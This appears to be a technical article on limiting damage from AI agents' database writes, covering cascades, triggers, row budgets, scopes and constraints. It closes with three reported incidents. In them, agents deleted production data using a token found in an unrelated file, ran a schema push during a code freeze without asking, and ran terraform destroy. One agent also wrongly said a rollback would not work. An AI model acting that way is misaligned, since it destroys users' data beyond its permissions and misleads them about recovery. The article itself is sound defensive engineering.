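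MySQL's REPLACE statement looks like an insert, but if a row with the same key already exists, MySQL deletes it and inserts the new version. *WL#17024*, a design document for MySQL 9, notes that the delete cascades to dependent rows and the insert doesn't restore them. An agent that used `REPLACE INTO customers` to correct customer 512's phone number would delete all 6,000 of that customer's orders. A tool that accepts only INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE already blocks REPLACE.

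### What triggers write elsewhere

A trigger can write to any table, and the agent's statement contains no predicate that the guard could use to count those writes. Suppose the shop has a trigger that returns goods to stock when an order is cancelled. If the agent cancels 900 orders with three items each, the trigger makes 2,700 changes in the table `stock`. The guard could only predict that number by analysing the trigger's code.

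It is easier to run the write in a transaction and measure how many rows it changes in each table. PostgreSQL's `pg_stat_xact_user_tables` view shows how many rows the current transaction has inserted, updated and deleted in each table. The tool compares these counts before and after the write, and commits only if every table is within its limit. The counts include rows changed by cascades and triggers. In MySQL, the tool could do something similar by trying the write on a copy of the database with no other clients, where the server-wide counters that Percona used would reflect only the trial write.

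Databases also differ in whether a cascade fires the dependent table's triggers. In MySQL it didn't until version 9.7, which MySQL (2026) released in April. Before then, if the shop used a trigger to log every deleted order, the cascade from customer 512 would have left no entry in that log, and the shop would have needed a backup to find out which orders were missing. Barnir's report of the problem stayed open for more than twenty years. PostgreSQL has fired such triggers for years, according to devtake's *MySQL just fixed a 20-year-old bug where cascade deletes silently skipped triggers*, while MariaDB, MySQL's main offshoot, still doesn't.

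Oracle left the new behaviour off by default because some applications may depend on the old one. Setting `enable_cascade_triggers` for a session turns it on. The shop could then enforce the limit in the database. Barnir's test trigger added 1 to a session variable for each changed row, and a similar trigger on `orders` could raise an error once the variable passes 1,000. An error in any trigger undoes the whole statement, including the deletion of the customer.

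The tool would have to reset the variable before each write and stop the agent from changing either setting. It should also block `SET foreign_key_checks=0`. With the checks off, MySQL neither cascades the delete nor refuses it, so deleting customer 512 would leave 6,000 orders that reference a customer who no longer exists.

### Single rows with a large effect

All of these writes change one row:

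| Write | Effect |
|---|---|
| set a country's tax rate to 0 in `settings` | every later order from that country has the wrong total |
| disable the only administrator's account | nobody can log in to repair the shop |
| mark a tenant as inactive | a whole company loses access |
| give a support account the role of administrator | one more person can change everything |

(A tenant is one of several companies that share an installation of the same software, and the application usually stores each one as a single row.)

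The threshold formula already covers this case. If a review costs 5, 2% of writes are mistaken and a wrong tax rate costs 2,000 to correct, the threshold is 5 / (0.02 × 2,000) = 0.125 rows. That is less than one row, so a person should review every write to the `settings` table, and the shop sets the table's threshold to 0.

Sometimes only one column is sensitive. A wrong note on an order is harmless, but a wrong total isn't. Both PostgreSQL and MySQL can restrict an account to certain columns:

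```
GRANT UPDATE (status, note) ON orders TO agent
```

The database then rejects any UPDATE by the agent that sets `total`, whether it matches one row or two million. This works only if the account does not also have permission to update the whole table, because that permission covers every column.

Somebody who knows the application has to decide which tables are sensitive. Small tables that many other tables refer to are good candidates, as are tables that the application reads on every request.

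### The right number of the wrong rows

Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel the 12 pending orders of customer 512, and the agent writes `customer_id=521`. Customer 521 also has 12 pending orders. The write cancels the wrong customer's orders, but it is within the threshold, matches the stated number and affects as many rows as the tool approved.

A declared scope catches this mistake. The program that starts the agent records what the task is about, for example the table `orders`, customer 512 and the column `status`. Before a write, the tool counts the matching rows that lie outside the scope:

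```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders
WHERE (customer_id=521 AND status='pending')
  AND (customer_id=512) IS NOT TRUE
```

The threshold for this count is 0. The query returns 12 here, so the tool blocks the statement. `IS NOT TRUE` makes the query include orders with no customer number, which a plain `NOT` would skip. Like an expected row count, the scope has to come from outside the agent, for example from the user's login or the support ticket.

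A scope works well for a task about one customer, one order or one day, but nobody can write a useful one in advance for a request such as "tidy up the product names".

An agent can also run the intended statement on the wrong database. Many companies test changes on a staging system, which is a close copy of production. Resetting 900 test accounts there is routine, but the same statement in production could lock out 900 customers, and the row count would be 900 in both cases.

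Prisma 8, whose refusals and error messages Madden describes, checks a database's schema version before changing its structure. Each database stores a marker identifying its version, and each migration (a prepared set of schema changes) declares the version it starts from. If the two differ, the migration doesn't run. Madden presents this as protection against a wrong connection string. It works when staging and production are at different versions, but not when they are at the same one, and it doesn't apply to an ordinary UPDATE.

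Separate passwords for staging and production are more reliable, because a tool that has only the staging password cannot run a statement on production. As a second check, each database can store the name of its environment in a row, and the tool can compare that name with the environment named in the task before the first write.

### The right rows with a wrong value

A user asks for a 10% price increase on 400 products, and the agent writes `SET price = price * 10`. The update changes the right 400 rows but multiplies each price by ten. A guard that checks only the predicate would miss this error because the error is in the new values.

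A sample of the rows before and after the change makes the error obvious. PostgreSQL has been able to return both versions from the UPDATE itself since version 18:

```
UPDATE products SET price = price * 10 WHERE season='winter'
RETURNING id, old.price, new.price
```

The tool runs the update in a transaction and shows the old and new values for a few rows. An increase from 20.00 to 200.00 is easy to spot in any one of them, so five rows are enough.

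Errors that affect only some of the rows are harder to find. Suppose the agent gets the factor right, but 20 of the 400 products are gift cards, which must sell at face value. A random sample of five products has only about a 23% chance of including a gift card. A sample of 50 has about a 94% chance, but few reviewers read 50 rows carefully. A count per category would list "gift cards: 20" on one line.

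The tool can also compute summary figures without a reviewer, such as the sum of the prices before and after the update and the largest ratio of new price to old. A rule that refuses any price change by more than a factor of two would stop the first mistake but not the gift card mistake, because gift card prices rise by 10% like all the others.

### Rules that the database enforces

The database can stop the gift-card mistake by itself. A CHECK constraint is a condition that every row of a table must meet:

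```
ALTER TABLE products ADD CHECK
  (category <> 'gift card' OR price = face_value)
```

If the agent's UPDATE breaks this rule for one gift card, the whole statement fails and all 400 prices stay unchanged. Rules like this are called integrity constraints. They define valid data and apply to every client, however many rows a write changes. But a constraint accepts any value that satisfies it, even a wrong one, such as a price of 200.00 for a jacket that should cost 22.00.

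Kalumin and Deshpande gave their two models university rules of a kind that a count guard does not check. One rule requires that two people with the same role have the same access profile. A write can break this rule by changing a single row, so any threshold above zero would let it through.

When the prompt listed the rules, the models added checks of varying quality, and their SQL became much longer. For the rule that a person's ID must be unique across three tables, the average statement grew from 16 words to 153. One response locked seven of the schema's eight tables to insert a single row, which would have blocked every other writer. Several responses contained unfilled placeholders and no warning about them. Only one of the 60 responses used PostgreSQL's general protection against simultaneous writes, the Serializable isolation level with retries. It is therefore safer to have the database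 enforce such rules than to list them in a prompt.

Most databases can enforce only simple rules, though. In PostgreSQL, a CHECK constraint checks one row at a time, so it can't prevent the refunds for an order from adding up to more than the order's total. The SQL standard has included a command for such rules, CREATE ASSERTION, since 1992. Kalumin and Deshpande know of only one major product that supports it, Oracle 26ai, and only with significant limitations.

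A developer can instead write a trigger that adds up the earlier refunds. The trigger also needs locks or Serializable transactions, because otherwise it can miss a refund that another program hasn't committed yet.

Kalumin and Deshpande propose that the database keep a compact index for each such rule. For the limit of five advisees per instructor, the index would store each instructor's current number of advisees, and every write would lock and update that number. With 256 simultaneous clients, their PostgreSQL prototype was up to 2.41 times as fast as the best correct alternative. The prototype doesn't intercept plain SQL, so it works only if every writer calls its special functions. An agent with `execute_sql` would bypass it unless the tool called those functions.

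They also suggest introducing a new rule in stages. At first the rule only raises alerts, and it starts to block writes once the alerts show that it fits the real data. The shop could do this with the gift-card rule, in case some old cards have a legitimate discount.

### Many writes below the threshold

The guard checks each statement separately, so it does not limit the total number of rows an agent changes across several statements. Suppose a user asks an agent to close old pending orders, and the agent goes through them one day at a time. It sends 200 statements that match 900 orders each. Every statement is under the threshold of 1,000, but together they close 180,000 orders, as many as the single UPDATE that the guard refuses. The agent may have good reasons to work in small steps, and here it is not trying to get past the guard.

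The remedy is a budget, a maximum number of rows that one session may change in one table. The tool keeps the running total in a table that the agent's account can't write to. Before each write, it reserves the counted rows:

```
UPDATE agent_budget SET used = used + 900
WHERE session_id = ? AND table_name = 'orders'
  AND used + 900 <= 5000
```

If this changes one row, the reservation succeeded and the tool runs the agent's write. If it changes none, the remaining budget is too small and the tool refuses. With a budget of 5,000, the first five writes close 4,500 orders and the tool refuses the sixth. The test and the addition are in one statement, so two parallel calls can't both reserve the same remaining rows. If the reservation and the write are in the same transaction, a rollback also returns the reserved rows to the budget.

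Each dependent row should count toward the budget for its own table. Deleting customer 512 would then count as one row in `customers`, 6,000 in `orders` and 18,000 in `order_items`, and the budget for `orders` would stop it.

An agent that corrects the same 900 orders five times uses up 4,500 rows of its session budget, although it has changed only 900 different rows. The shop can accept this or store the keys of the changed rows and count each row once. The budget resets with each new session, so an agent that runs all day in short sessions also needs a daily limit for its account.

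The size of the budget can be based on the tool's log. If normal sessions change at most 2,000 orders, a limit of 5,000 rarely interrupts anyone. When a write would take a session past the limit, the tool can ask a person about the whole job. For example, it can report that five writes have changed 4,500 orders so far and that the next would change 900 more. The reviewer makes one decision instead of 200 and sees a pattern that no single request would have shown.

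Some products use the word "budget" for a different limit. Prisma 8's setting, which Madden shows as `budgets({ maxRows: 10_000 })`, stops a runaway query, but it applies to each query separately, so it wouldn't add up the rows from the 200 statements. CockroachDB's limit on written rows adds up the statements in one transaction, but the agent's connection will usually commit after each statement, so each would be counted separately.

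### Commands without a useful row count

Some SQL commands destroy data without reporting any affected rows, and some writes look like reads.

| Statement | Number the tool gets back | What the shop loses | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DROP TABLE orders` | none or 0 | 2,000,000 orders and the table itself | refuse by type |
| `TRUNCATE orders` | none or 0 | 2,000,000 orders | refuse by type |
| `ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN delivered_at` | none or 0 | 1,700,000 delivery dates | count the filled values, then ask a person |
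| `SELECT close_old_orders()` | 1 row returned | depends on the function | run every read in a read-only transaction |

The third statement leaves all the rows in place, so comparing the table's row count before and after would show no difference. `SELECT COUNT(delivered_at) FROM orders` counts only the rows that have a date, so a reviewer can use it to see how many dates are lost.

`close_old_orders` is a stored function, code that the database keeps and runs on request. A parser classifies a call to it as a SELECT because the UPDATE is inside the function. In PostgreSQL, a read-only transaction rejects the UPDATE when the function reaches it, as it rejects a DELETE inside a WITH clause. If the agent needs the function, the shop can offer it as a separate tool with its own limit.

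Schema changes often don't pass through the SQL tool. A coding agent usually runs a command such as `prisma db push` or `drizzle-kit push --force`, which changes the database to match the schema in the project's code. Madden warns that these commands, which are meant for development, delete any data that no longer fits. They open their own connection, so their statements bypass a guard in `execute_sql`.

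Older versions of Prisma carried a similar risk when planning a migration. They replayed all earlier migrations in a disposable "shadow" database, which they emptied without asking at the start of every run. With some hosting services, the developer had to enter the shadow database's address by hand. If somebody entered the production address instead, planning a migration would erase the production database. Madden links this to a case from late July 2026, in which a developer found every table of a production database empty ten minutes into an agent session.

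Prisma 8 calculates a migration without a second database and labels each step as additive, widening, data or destructive. A tool can use these labels to send every destructive step to a person without knowing how many rows the step affects.

### Three accidents outside the guard's view

The best-documented accident of this type happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups.

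Crane, the founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment when it found a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent then sent a single web request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's ID. The volume held production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

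When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That fits the events, but a model generates such an explanation after the fact, and it doesn't reliably show what caused the action.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the next day helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. Railway later recovered the data, Abdelwahab reports in the company's article *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's website already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours, but the interface the agent called carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the same delay there.

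Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to certain operations or environments. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to a single project existed, but concedes that the set-up page didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, the agent had a token with more power than its purpose required.

A count guard could not have stopped this request because the agent sent no SQL, so nothing passed through a database tool. A request to delete a volume also has no predicate for selecting rows to count. The provider deletes the storage underneath the database without the database processing a statement. Only limits at the provider could have stopped the request, such as a narrower token or a confirmation that the agent can't give itself.

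In July 2025, Replit user Jason Lemkin lost records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies during a code freeze. According to LatestLY, the agent said it had run `npm run db:push` without asking. That command is normally a project's shortcut for a schema command like the ones above. If the agent had instead sent one DELETE for each group, a threshold of 1,000 rows would have stopped both, but the schema command gave a guard no row count to check. Fortune reported that the agent also told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work, but he then recovered the data himself. Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases.

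The third accident destroyed DataTalks.Club's course platform in February 2026. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. The state file was still on the old laptop, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build duplicates.

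Grigorev asked the agent, Claude Code, to delete only the duplicates, and copied the old Terraform folder over for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder, replacing the new state file with the old one, and then ran `terraform destroy`. The old file listed the production system, so the command removed the database, the network and the automatic backups. The cloud provider found a remaining copy and restored it after 24 hours. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows, but none of the commands specified rows to delete.

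Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection, so the provider won't delete the database until somebody switches the protection off. He notes that a command can also switch it off, so he no longer lets the agent run Terraform. He also keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a script restores the latest automatic backup to a new database and runs a `SELECT COUNT(*)` on one table to check that the copy works.
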